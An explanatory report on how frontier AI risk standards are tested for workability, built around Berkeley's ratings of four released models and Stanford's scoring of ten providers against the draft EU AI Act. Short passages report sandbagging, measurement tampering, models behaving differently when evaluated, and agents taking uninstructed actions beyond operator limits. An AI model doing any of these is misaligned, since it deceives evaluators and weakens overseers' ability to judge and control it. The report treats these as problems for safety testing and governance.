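# How governance standards for frontier AI are tested for workability

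## What it means for an AI standard to be workable

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. These models can write software, advise on laboratory work and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and their abilities could pose severe risks to public safety. Since 2023, government agencies, standards bodies and developers have published documents on managing those risks. A developer who follows them works out what could go wrong with a model, decides how much risk to accept, tests for dangerous capabilities, and adds safeguards or holds the model back if the tests show too much risk.

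In the broad sense, a standard is any document that someone can check a developer's conduct against, including formal international standards, codes of practice, legal requirements and a company's own published policy. A standard is workable when the people it addresses can understand it and carry it out with their current knowledge and resources, and when someone else can check that they did. Workability is different from effectiveness. A rule can be easy to follow and verify without reducing the danger, and a rule that would reduce it may require a measurement that nobody knows how to take.

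### Risk, tolerance and thresholds

The vocabulary of risk management comes from industries that have dealt with physical danger for decades. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) divides risk management into five stages. During planning, an organisation states what its system is for and sets criteria for judging risk. It then identifies how harm could occur, analyses how likely and how severe each harm would be, and evaluates the results against the criteria. Finally, it mitigates the risk until it is acceptable. The risk before any safeguards is called inherent risk, and the risk that remains afterwards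 is called residual risk.

For the middle stages, many manufacturers use a grid. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) gives a three-level example. The manufacturer grades each hazardous situation for severity, from temporary discomfort to death, and for likelihood, from rare to frequent. The cell where the two grades meet gives the risk level, and the company's policy determines whether that level is acceptable or must be reduced.

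A workable AI standard depends on a risk tolerance, the most risk that an organisation will accept. Mature industries express it in numbers. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, convert into one such event per 114,155 plane-years. Ziosi and colleagues report that Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Campos and colleagues want numerical tolerances for AI too. Where a harm is hard to measure, they would set a probability for a specific scenario, for example at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

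AI developers mostly set thresholds, which are stated levels of capability or risk that trigger a required response. They usually define these by capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reproduces a threshold from OpenAI that a model reaches when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Before OpenAI deploys such a model, safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. People in the field call this pairing of trigger and response an if-then commitment.

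Some notation shows how the two approaches connect. Let *k* be a model's measured capability, *c* the measured strength of the safeguards around it, *R*(*k*, *c*) the resulting risk and *T* the tolerance. The developer needs *R*(*k*, *c*) ≤ *T*. Campos and colleagues point out that fixing any two of capability, safeguards and tolerance determines the third, so a given tolerance and capability require a minimum strength of safeguards. A risk model connects the three by describing a step-by-step scenario from the model's abilities to real harm, with an estimated probability at each step. A framework that contains a *k* and a *c*, but neither a *T* nor a risk model, still implies some tolerance, but outsiders cannot work out what it is.

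### Who writes the standards, and whether they bind

NIST released its AI risk management framework in January 2023, after workshops and public comment on two drafts. The framework has four functions. Govern covers an organisation's policies, roles and culture; Map covers what a system is for and whom it could affect; Measure covers testing and tracking the risks that emerge; and Manage covers using those measurements to monitor and respond to risks. Each function is divided into short statements of desired outcomes. Map 1.5, for example, reads in full: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." NIST does not prescribe what the tolerance should be. The framework is voluntary, organisations may pick the parts that suit them, and NIST states that the actions in it are not a checklist. NIST also writes profiles, which are versions of the framework for one kind of technology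 or user. Its overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), lists a profile for generative AI from July 2024 and a plan for another on critical infrastructure.

ISO/IEC 23894 applies ISO 31000, the general risk management standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), to AI. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write standards by consensus, and ISO reviews its own every five years, according to Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*. ISO/IEC (2023) describe 23894 as guidance that any organisation can customise to its context, so it is not binding by itself. European law can give a formal standard more weight. Pouget and Zuhdi explain that under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows a standard adopted by the European standards bodies is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement.

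The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice falls between guidance and law. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, and the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) announced the final version that July. Signing is voluntary, but companies must meet their duties under the AI Act whether or not they sign. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) confirms that companies can show compliance by adhering to the code. Those that don't sign must prove compliance some other way. The safety and security chapter, which matters most for frontier AI, applies only to the few providers whose models carry what the Act calls systemic risk.

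The remaining kind of document is the frontier AI framework, a company's own published policy on how it identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. METR counted twelve in December 2025, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. All twelve cover deployment safeguards and some form of accountability. Nine have capability thresholds, and eight include conditions under which the company would halt development. Most of these frameworks followed a voluntary pledge that sixteen companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. California's SB 53 has since required large developers to publish such a framework and comply with it, which makes a company's own policy legally binding.

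Companies can also rewrite their frameworks whenever they like. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, whereas ISO reviews its standards on a five-year cycle. Anyone who tests a company's framework has to specify which version, and the company may replace that version before the results are published.

### Why there is doubt

Most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models and were written for narrow systems, such as a program that reads X-rays. The maker of such a program can state its intended use, which is where ISO-style risk management begins. A frontier model has no single intended use. Customers adapt it, connect it to other tools and build it into products, so the standards' division of labour between producers, providers and users becomes less clear. In their 2026 survey, Ziosi and colleagues found little guidance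 on where a developer's responsibility ends in such cases, and no standardised way even to list the dependencies between components.

Company frameworks deal with specific dangers and triggers. But a 2025 study by Ziosi and colleagues, which compared five of them with the international standards, found that they often don't state what the company means by risk, why it chose a given threshold, or how a test result translates into likelihood and severity. The international standards call for all of this, but in terms too abstract to help someone working with a frontier model.

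In its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, NIST acknowledged that there was no consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure AI risk, and that a risk management framework may be "not yet readily applicable" where questions of risk tolerance remain unresolved. It left evaluation of the framework's effectiveness to future work and promised a review with formal input from the AI community no later than 2028. NIST is already revising the framework, but the reason on record is political and does not concern whether users found any requirement impractical. In a July 2025 plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

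Incident response is one practice that people are still inventing. Conventional cybersecurity guidance treats a computer system as the target of an incident, but an AI agent can also cause one. After a workshop with more than 400 participants, NIST concluded that response cycles built for ordinary software "may fracture or be incomplete" for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. On 16 October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The agencies had to define a new kind of event, the control incident, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach its operator's limits. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes these practices as the first government effort to advise designers and deployers on the risks of AI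 agents.

### Five questions to keep apart

People who complain that a standard "doesn't work" may have quite different complaints in mind.

A workable standard needs clear requirements. The EU AI Act requires that the data behind high-risk systems have "appropriate statistical properties", but Pouget and Zuhdi note that the Act does not specify the phrase any further. Two conscientious engineers could therefore measure different things when applying it.

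One test of whether a standard is workable is whether anyone can do what it requires. Measure 2.6 in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) calls for a demonstration that a system's residual risk does not exceed the risk tolerance. This requirement is easy to understand, but meeting it takes an estimate of residual risk that can be compared with the tolerance. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found no clear methods for defining acceptable levels of risk in frontier AI or for linking capabilities to those levels.

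A standard can also be unworkable because it takes too long to follow, even when a developer knows exactly how to follow it. Risk assessment is most burdensome when it holds up a finished model. Campos and colleagues therefore propose that developers model the risks, choose the tolerance and thresholds, and predict the necessary safeguards before the final training run. Only the measurements and open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for unforeseen problems, would be left for the end.

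A workable standard must also let outsiders tell whether a developer has complied. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed twelve company frameworks and found commitments so vague that it is difficult to tell whether companies have kept them. More precise wording would not fully solve this problem, because companies hold much of the evidence internally. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the shortage of outside assessments partly to scarce public information and the absence of standardised external audits.

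These four questions concern workability. The fifth, whether the requirement reduces risk, concerns effectiveness, and a standard can satisfy the other four without reducing risk. For example, several companies consider a model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of models already on the market. Suppose developers commit to releasing a model only if its marginal risk is small, and everyone understands the rule, has the resources to apply it and can check the result. If each company compares its model with the latest release, each release can add little risk while the total keeps rising, which Ziosi and colleagues call a "boiling frog" dynamic in their 2026 survey.

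A standard can also do well on one measure of workability and badly on another. Two developers, xAI and Magic, rely heavily on numerical benchmark scores for their thresholds, while most others describe dangerous abilities in words. A score on a public benchmark is about as clear and checkable as a threshold can be, but it may be a poor guide to danger. Test conditions differ from real use, and models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated and behave differently, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. Microsoft's framework instead asks whether a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone building a weapon. That is much closer to what matters, but experts could disagree at length about whether a model meets it. A tester who considered only clarity would rate Microsoft's framework lower, and might well be wrong to do so.

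### What testers look at

Tests of workability differ mainly in the evidence available to the tester, and published documents are the easiest to get. In a public-information test, outsiders use only these documents to apply a standard to existing models or companies. They first break the standard into criteria, each a single checkable item, and then write a rubric that sets out what evidence earns which score. For NIST's Map 1.5, one criterion might be that the developer has stated a risk tolerance. A rubric could give no marks if the developer has published nothing on this, half marks for a described scenario without a probability, and full marks for a probability and a severity over a fixed period. The tester chooses these gradations, and NIST's one sentence would also support a stricter rubric or a much more lenient one. So when two scorers disagree, the cause may be the standard, the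 rubric or the company's wording. A low score is also ambiguous, because a company that has done the work and kept it private looks the same to outsiders as one that has done nothing.

Other testers evaluate the models themselves. They measure, for instance, how useful a model is in a cyberattack, and check whether they can clearly tell if it crosses a framework's thresholds. This tests feasibility in a way that reading the framework cannot, but the findings are subject to the weaknesses of the evaluations. Red-teaming results can vary with who is on the team, its instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the tools the model is allowed to use.

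In policy prototyping, the organisations that would have to follow a draft rule try it out before anyone adopts it. They can report how many hours it took and where staff got stuck, which outsiders rarely see, though they also have a stake in how the rule turns out. A reviewer with inside access, meaning access to a developer's non-public records, staff or models, can check whether people did what the developer's policy assigns to them. Once a rule has legal force, filings, incident reports and enforcement provide further evidence, but that record is short. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged it too early to assess in detail how the new requirements in the EU, South Korea and California would affect practice.

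Tests on public documents or released models are often retrospective, meaning the tester applies the standard to a model that already exists. This is convenient because the model is available to examine and no launch date depends on the result. But NIST intends risk management to continue throughout a system's life, and warns that measurements early in that life may differ from later ones. A retrospective test cannot show whether a team in the middle of training would have had the information, time or authority to do what the standard requires. The planning that Campos and colleagues want finished before the final training run is already over, so testers can request the documents but cannot observe a team trying to produce them.

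## Berkeley's risk-management profile applied to released models

By October 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had retrospectively tested their draft guidance on four recently released models: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. The guidance was a profile of NIST's framework for general-purpose models, intended mainly for the companies that build the largest ones. Barrett (2023), in *Future Proof?*, reported the test and said that more than 70 people had given input on the profile and that two full drafts were public.

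Version 1.0 came out that November with nine priority steps for developers, up from the seven Barrett had listed in October. The additions concern who in the supply chain should take responsibility for a risk, and how to keep track of risks that nobody can measure yet. Trying the draft on real models may have exposed these gaps, or reviewers may have pointed them out.

### How the authors chose what to ask for

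The team also checked on paper whether its guidance was workable. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) explain the method in the appendices to version 1.1 of *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*. They collected ideas from the literature, specialists and readers of the public drafts. They then wrote small, simple pieces of guidance on topics where useful advice seemed possible straight away, and moved harder topics to a roadmap for later versions.

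The Berkeley profile sets seven criteria for its guidance. The guidance should be clear enough to act on alongside NIST's framework or a similar standard, and usable at the main stages of a system's life, such as design and testing. It should provide meaningful, testable indicators of whether a system is trustworthy, or at least let a developer document its risk management. It should fit existing standards and regulations, as well as businesses' existing risk management. Readers should be unlikely to misread it in ways that do more harm than good, and it should still apply to the AI systems of the next ten years. Accepting documentation in place of testable indicators is a large concession, because a developer can document a process thoroughly without learning whether its model is safe.

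The roadmap lists topics that did not yet meet these criteria. Barrett and colleagues would like to advise developers on interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, but they say the field has few methods that are competitive in real applications. They also deferred guidance on measurement tampering, in which an AI system manipulates several measurements to create the illusion of good results, because the best detection method in early research was not robust. They held back most guidance on AI agents because too little was known about how agents behaved in practice. The test on released models therefore covered only requirements they already considered feasible.

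Even so, the full profile is long. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?*, singled out nine steps as the minimum. In plain words, a developer should:

1. Check that the steps below are up to date, and use their results, before each major decision to go ahead with developing or deploying a model.
2. Take on the risk management tasks for which it has the information or ability, or is much better placed than others in the supply chain.
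3. Set risk-tolerance thresholds that rule out unacceptable risks.
4. Identify the uses and misuses that it can reasonably foresee, and their possible effects on people, including on their fundamental rights.
5. Work out whether the model could lead to severe or catastrophic harm, for instance because the same error occurs in many high-stakes settings at once.
6. Have red teams probe the model for dangerous capabilities and vulnerabilities.
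7. Keep track of important risks even if it cannot measure them yet.
8. Reduce risks throughout the model's life, with measures such as independent audits and gradual increases in scale.
9. Report the risks to the people they concern, including regulators, affected communities and the companies that build on the model.

Each line comes with more detailed guidance. For example, to reduce risk during training, Barrett and colleagues advise developers to increase computing power in steps, such as no more than threefold at a time, and to test the model after each step. They also say that a developer planning to publish a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) should first offer controlled access for long enough to see whether substantial harm emerges.

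### The rating scale

The team rated four models on nine steps, making 36 judgements. It rated how far it found the guidance fulfilled as High, Medium or Low, or as Unclear where it found too little information to decide. The team published a detailed rationale for its ratings in an appendix to version 1.0.

The Unclear rating separates missing evidence from evidence of poor practice. For example, a model might have four High ratings, two Medium, one Low and two Unclear. If High is worth two points, Medium one and Low none, counting Unclear as zero gives 10 points out of 18, or 56%. Leaving out the two Unclear steps gives 10 out of 14, or 71%. If the developer had carried out both steps fully in private, the correct score would be 14 out of 18, or 78%. All three figures are consistent with the same public record, and a reader who saw only one could not tell how much missing information had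 affected it.

Raters cannot tell from the words High, Medium and Low alone where to draw the lines, as the step on risk-tolerance thresholds illustrates. In that step, Barrett and colleagues ask for policies that prevent risks with a substantial probability of severe outcomes that the developer has not adequately mitigated. The thresholds can be numbers, descriptions or a combination, and should reflect both widely recognised notions of unacceptable risk and the company's own tolerance. For frontier models, Barrett and colleagues suggest considering a margin of safety between the worst plausible failure and the threshold.

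The table below is an illustration using an imaginary developer. Its dividing lines are one possible reading of the guidance, not the Berkeley team's own.

| Rating | What the developer has published | Reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| High | It will not release a model that gives novices substantial help in making a biological weapon. If test results come within a stated margin of that level, it will halt development until safeguards are in place. | The statement describes an unacceptable outcome, ties it to a decision and includes a margin of safety. |
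| Medium | It will not release a model that poses a catastrophic risk. | The developer commits to a limit but does not explain what would count as reaching it. |
| Low | It weighs benefits against risks case by case before each release. | The developer describes how it decides, and the description contains no limit. |
| Unclear | A safety committee applies internal release criteria. | The criteria may include a threshold, but outsiders cannot see them. |

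Raters could still disagree about cases that fall between the rows. Suppose the developer has published only a usage policy that forbids customers from using its model to design weapons. One rater might give Medium, because Barrett and colleagues' guidance on this step includes bans on unacceptable uses. Another might give Low, because a ban on customers doesn't limit what the developer itself will build or release.

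The statement in the High row contains no probability, and the Berkeley guidance does not require one, so a developer can do well on this step without the numerical tolerances that Campos and colleagues want. A separate working paper, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), later addressed where to set such limits. It drew on a roundtable in Berkeley and a virtual workshop with people from industry, academia, civil society and government.

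### What the test could not see

Barrett and colleagues state two limitations of their test. They used only public information, and they applied the guidance as outsiders to finished models, whereas developers would apply it during development.

Because the team saw only public documents, a careful developer that publishes little can be rated Low or Unclear. This may happen even when the developer follows the guidance, since Barrett and colleagues accept that developers can keep some details, such as security vulnerabilities, out of public documents, especially if auditors can see them. Outside raters also cannot check a company's claim of extensive red-team testing against internal records, so a polished account of shallow testing may be rated too high.

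Relying on public evidence affects the ratings of some steps more than others. When a developer reports its risks to the public, the report itself is much of the evidence that it has done so. A running list of risks that nobody can measure yet is an internal document, which a company has little reason to publish. Two steps could therefore receive different ratings simply because only one of them produces public evidence.

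Assessing a model after its release mainly complicates the steps that depend on timing. A system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks, may show that the developer did the right work but not whether decision-makers saw the results before committing to a launch. A threshold looks the same whether the company set it before or after seeing its test results. Outsiders would also struggle to find out how much computing power the developer added between rounds of testing. Hindsight can distort ratings too, because a misuse that seems obvious a year after release may have been hard to foresee during training.

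The four companies had released their models before version 1.0 existed, so a Low rating meant that a company's existing practice, as far as the public could see, fell short of the guidance. It did not show that the company had tried to follow the finished profile and failed. The ratings are therefore weak evidence about feasibility. Every model could be rated Low on an easy step because nobody had yet asked companies to take it.

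The test also could not establish how much the guidance would cost to follow, because it relied on reading published documents. Barrett and colleagues expect minimal costs for companies that build applications on someone else's model, because only some of the guidance applies to them and the most expensive parts generally do not. They expect higher costs for the developers of the underlying models.

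### Authors as testers

The people who tested the guidance had also written it, so the exercise is a weak check on clarity. They already knew what they meant by any ambiguous phrase, which a compliance officer would have to work out from the text alone. They also had a stake in the outcome, because guidance looks more usable when it produces sensible ratings. Readers can follow and dispute the reasoning in the published rationales, but cannot tell from them whether an independent rater would have reached the same ratings.

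The choice of models also made the test partly circular, because Barrett and colleagues based the profile partly on what leading developers were already doing. OpenAI, for example, had listed categories of potential misuse when it announced GPT-2 in 2019, released that model in stages, and offered GPT-3 and GPT-4 through an interface it controlled. Guidance modelled on these practices will suit the company that used them. A High rating for GPT-4 on such a step would be evidence that at least one company could carry it out, but a smaller company, or one that publishes its model weights, might find it much harder.

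Barrett and colleagues claim only that the exercise can help illustrate what the steps mean for real systems, and it is well suited to that. A developer who wonders what "set risk-tolerance thresholds" involves can learn more from a reasoned rating of an actual model than from the instruction alone. Showing that developers could follow the guidance would require a trial in which developers apply it themselves.

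### Version 1.1 and the profile for agents

For version 1.1, published in January 2025, the team repeated the retrospective test on newer models and moved the test from an appendix into a separate document. It barely changed the wording of the nine steps. Elsewhere, Barrett and colleagues shifted the emphasis from complete AI systems to the underlying models. They also added actions from NIST's generative AI profile and resources on red-teaming, transparency, training data audits and protecting model weights.

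To address the reliability of testing, the authors expanded their discussion of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on an evaluation of dangerous capabilities, and of situational awareness, a model's knowledge about itself and the people interacting with it. If a model sandbags, its developer can publish an honest, detailed red-teaming report that is still wrong. A rater working from that report would have no reason to withhold a High rating.

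Barrett and colleagues do not attribute any of the changes in version 1.1 to lessons from the first test. Several of the changes follow new publications and rules, including the final text of the EU AI Act. The authors had also referred in several places to US Executive Order 14110, which the government rescinded on 20 January 2025, after they had finished the text. The nine steps do not depend on the order, but its rescission suggests how hard it will be to write detailed guidance that lasts ten years.

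In February 2026 the same Berkeley centre published a separate profile for AI agents, a topic version 1.1 had largely left for later. Bay Area Science's *Introducing the Agentic AI Risk Management Profile* (2026) dates the launch event to 11 February. According to PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, the 67-page document sorts agents into six levels of autonomy, from direct human control to full autonomy. For the two highest levels it calls for stronger oversight, including emergency shutdown and comprehensive activity logs. PPC Land describes the guidance and its stated limitations at length but mentions no test on existing agents, so it is unconfirmed whether the authors ran one.

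A retrospective test would probably be harder for agents than it was for GPT-4 and its contemporaries. The agent profile divides responsibility among model developers, vendors, the businesses that buy agents and the people who use them. A rater would need to know which tools a particular business had given its agent, what the agent could do without approval, and who could shut it down. A model's system card is unlikely to contain that information, because the business makes those choices after the developer has released the model.

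## Stanford's scoring of ten providers against the draft EU AI Act

In June 2023, four months before the Berkeley team reported its test, researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) ran a similar exercise on a text they had not written. The European Parliament had adopted its draft of the EU's AI Act by 499 votes to 28. The draft placed duties on providers of foundation models, which are large models that one organisation trains and many others adapt to their own uses. The final Act calls them general-purpose AI models. The day after the vote, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023), in *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, compared ten providers' practices with the draft and found that most fell well short of it.

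The Stanford researchers also argued that compliance was already feasible, and supported this claim about workability with a simple calculation on the scores. The scores are out of date, because the draft changed before it became law and newer models have overtaken all ten. The calculation still deserves attention because anyone who scores a group of companies can repeat it.

### Twelve requirements out of 22

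The team extracted 22 requirements for foundation model providers from the 349-page draft and kept the 12 it could judge from public information. Three concern training data (its sources, governance and copyright status), and two concern computing power and energy. Four concern the model itself (its capabilities and limitations, risks and mitigations, evaluations, and testing). The other three concern deployment: whether people can tell that content is machine-generated, which EU member states the model is available in, and what documentation goes to companies that build on it.

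Some of the ten omissions hardly matter, because checking that a provider had stated its own name would have been trivial and nobody could yet test a duty to keep documents for ten years. But the team left out the duties to run a quality management system, to build in safeguards against unlawful output, and to achieve "appropriate levels" of safety, predictability and cybersecurity throughout a model's life. The duty on safety levels was arguably the core of the draft for anyone concerned with severe risks.

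Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they could not assess a few of the most substantive requirements, largely because companies disclosed too little and established standards did not exist. Their scores therefore underestimate the difficulty of complying with all 22 requirements. Any tester who scores only the requirements that can be checked with public information risks the same bias, because leaving out the others doesn't lower any provider's score.

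### From legal duties to points

Each provider could earn 0 to 4 points per requirement, for a maximum of 48. The draft stated its duties in general terms and did not specify precisely how to interpret or enforce them, so the team had to write a scale for each one.

The team's *Rubric for Grading Foundation Model Providers' Compliance* sets out the scales. On risks and mitigations, a provider earned one point each for listing the risks, listing its mitigations, describing how well the mitigations work, and justifying why it could not mitigate the remaining risks. A company that warned that its model can help people write malware and mentioned that it had added a filter would get 2 points. If it then published tests in which the filter missed half of all malicious requests, and explained why no better filter was available, it would get 4 points for disclosing more, even though its model was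 as dangerous as before.

The team measured disclosure even where the draft required something else. The draft would have required providers to reduce energy consumption and build in the means of measuring it, but only once the relevant European standards existed. The Stanford scale instead awards points for publishing energy use and emissions, how they were measured, and any steps to reduce them. A provider with an efficient data centre but no published figures would score 0, although it might be doing what the legislators wanted.

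The draft called for a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the use of copyrighted training data. To get full marks on Stanford's scale, a provider had to finely separate copyrighted material from other material, though a regulator might well have accepted less detail. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their reading of the draft is not genuine statutory interpretation.

### How closely the scorers agreed

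The two lead authors independently scored every provider on every requirement, producing 120 scores each. All four authors then discussed the scores and merged them into a single set. Before the merger, the two scorers' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.74.

Kappa corrects a flaw in simple percentages. If nearly every company publishes nothing, two people who write down zeros without reading a word will agree most of the time. The statistic therefore measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

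κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The chance agreement is the sum, over all grades, of the share of cases in which one scorer gave that grade multiplied by the share in which the other scorer gave it. Kappa is 1 if the scorers always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance.

Suppose two scorers judge the same 100 disclosures as adequate or inadequate. In both of the invented cases below, they agree on 80. Of the other 20, each scorer rates as adequate 10 that the other rates as inadequate.

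| | Mixed disclosures | Mostly poor disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Both scorers choose "adequate" | 40 | 2 |
| Both scorers choose "inadequate" | 40 | 78 |
| The scorers disagree | 20 | 20 |
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.05 |

With the mixed disclosures, each scorer chooses "adequate" half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. With the mostly poor disclosures, each scorer chooses "adequate" only 12% of the time. Chance agreement rises to 0.12² + 0.88² ≈ 0.79, and the same 80% agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.05.

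A kappa of 0.74 means that the Stanford scorers' agreement was 74% of the way from chance to perfect. The share of scores on which they agreed would be higher. If both had used the five grades equally often, they would have agreed on 20% of scores by chance. A kappa of 0.74 would then mean that they agreed on about 79%, leaving the panel some 25 disagreements to settle.

This is good agreement for a five-point scale, especially because the rubric leaves some choices open. A provider that discusses specific copyrighted materials in a grounded way earns "2–3 points", so two scorers could interpret the evidence identically and still differ by one point. Kappa in its basic form also counts a one-point difference as heavily as a four-point difference.

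The two scorers applied their own team's rubric, so the agreement figure, like the Berkeley ratings, does not show whether an outsider would reach the same scores. If the team misread the draft Act when writing the rubric, the scorers could agree perfectly and still be wrong about compliance.

### The results

The totals below come from the score sheet reprinted in *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), except for GPT-NeoX's 29, which comes from The Decoder's *No foundational LLM currently complies with EU AI Act*.

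| Model | Provider | Score out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | BigScience, with Hugging Face | 36 |
| GPT-NeoX | EleutherAI | 29 |
| PaLM 2 | Google | 27 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 25 |
| Command | Cohere | 23 |
| Stable Diffusion v2 | Stability AI | 22 |
| LLaMA | Meta | 21 |
| Jurassic-2 | AI21 Labs | 8 |
| Claude | Anthropic | 7 |
| Luminous | Aleph Alpha | 5 |

Many providers got only 0 or 1 point in four areas: copyrighted data, computing power and energy, risk mitigation, and evaluation and testing. The reasons seem to differ, and they matter for workability. OpenAI knew the size of GPT-4 and the hardware it had used, but withheld both, citing competition and safety in its technical report on the model. A low score for such an omission doesn't show whether the requirement is feasible.

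The law had not settled whether companies could train on copyrighted works at all, which gave them a reason to keep quiet about copyright. Evaluation was a harder case. The field had no settled standards for measuring misuse or robustness, so even a provider willing to comply might not have known how.

The Stanford researchers were most worried about risk mitigation. Klyman told Axios (*Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds*) that outsiders cannot tell how risky some of the models are because providers often do not disclose how effective their safeguards are. None of the ten providers explained why it could not mitigate its remaining risks, although the draft expressly required them to.

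The scores also differed according to how providers released their models. Providers such as EleutherAI, BigScience and Meta had made their models broadly available, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept theirs behind their own products and interfaces. EleutherAI earned 19 of the 20 points for data and computing resources, but only 10 of the remaining 28. Google earned 11 of the 12 points for deployment and 16 of the other 36. Bommasani and colleagues find this unsurprising because groups that release models openly tend to value transparency but have difficulty monitoring how people use the models afterwards. A company that runs its model on its own servers can monitor use, and may regard its training data as a trade secret or a legal liability.

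### Could one provider do it all?

Since no provider came near the maximum score of 48, Bommasani and colleagues considered whether any could. They took the higher of OpenAI's and BigScience's scores on each requirement and added these up to get 42, or 87.5% of the maximum. They concluded that the 12 requirements would bring substantive change while "remaining within reach for providers".

Their total is a peer ceiling, the score a developer would get by matching the best score among its peers on every criterion. If *s*(*i*, *j*) is the score of provider *i* on criterion *j*, the ceiling is the sum over all *j* of the largest *s*(*i*, *j*) that any provider achieved. The Stanford team used two providers, but the calculation works for any number.

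BigScience's BLOOM scored 36 points and would have gained 6 by matching OpenAI wherever OpenAI did better. OpenAI scored 25 and would have gained 17 by doing the same with BigScience's scores. The combined best score of 42 therefore comes mostly from BLOOM. BigScience was a research collaboration with little commercial reason to hide its data or hardware, so it is a weak precedent for a company with rivals.

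For each of the 42 points, a real organisation had already done what the rubric required, so a company could not dismiss any of those practices as unheard of. But a single organisation may not be able to do them all. Suppose an open developer scores 4 on training data and 1 on deployment, and a closed developer scores 1 and 4. The peer ceiling is 4 + 4 = 8, but each developer's total is 5. Whether either could reach 8 depends on the reason for its low score.

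Closed providers face mainly commercial and legal obstacles to disclosure, since nothing technical prevents a company from describing its training data while keeping control of its model. Bommasani and colleagues expect that disclosure would be commercially feasible if providers acted collectively, through industry standards or regulation. This is persuasive for facts such as computing power, because no company is put at a disadvantage if its rivals must publish the same figures, but less so for copyright, because making every developer reveal which books it used would not protect any of them from publishers' legal claims.

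Open developers face a problem that is harder to fix. A provider can earn up to three of the rubric's four points on machine-generated content for labelling within its direct purview, for example through its own interface. Once people can run a model on their own machines, much of its use falls outside that purview. Bommasani and colleagues accept that open release may make some deployment disclosures difficult. A score of 42 therefore looks attainable for a closed provider willing to publish, but doubtful for an open one.

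A peer ceiling can also understate what companies are able to do. At least one of the six missing points was for explaining why some risks remain unmitigated, which none of the ten providers had done, though a company that can train a foundation model should be able to write such an explanation. The 54% peer ceiling in SaferAI's scoring of twelve company frameworks may also be too low, because some practices that no company has adopted may still be possible.

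The calculation also leaves out cost. Bommasani and colleagues believe that much of the extra work would be minimal compared with building the model, but they did not measure it. The ceiling covers only the 12 requirements they scored. In their introduction, they claim more broadly that providers can feasibly comply with the AI Act. The scores cannot support that claim, because nobody had tested the duty to reach appropriate levels of safety.

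### What the final Act kept

The Act that entered into force in August 2024 requires much of the same information, but mostly not for the public. *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, 2024) counts 25 requirements for general-purpose models, most of which oblige providers to give information to public authorities or to companies that build on the model. The law firm Taylor Wessing's guide, *Obligations on GPAI providers*, lists computing resources, training time and known or estimated energy consumption as part of the technical documentation. The Stanford team had looked for all three in public sources.

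The final Act requires providers to publish only one disclosure specific to these models, a sufficiently detailed summary of the training data. The summary no longer has to single out copyrighted material. The Parliament's draft treated all providers alike, but the final Act imposes most duties to act, such as evaluating models, mitigating risks and reporting incidents, only on providers of models with systemic risk. The maximum fine rose from 2% to 3% of worldwide turnover.

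A provider could comply fully with the final Act and still do badly on the Stanford rubric, because the authorities would hold documents that outside scorers never see. The public summaries have also been incomplete or missing. When enforcement began in August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, found 39 summaries and judged that about 20 more were missing. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most earned a C for transparency and that no provider named the specific websites it had crawled, although the official template requests them.

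### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

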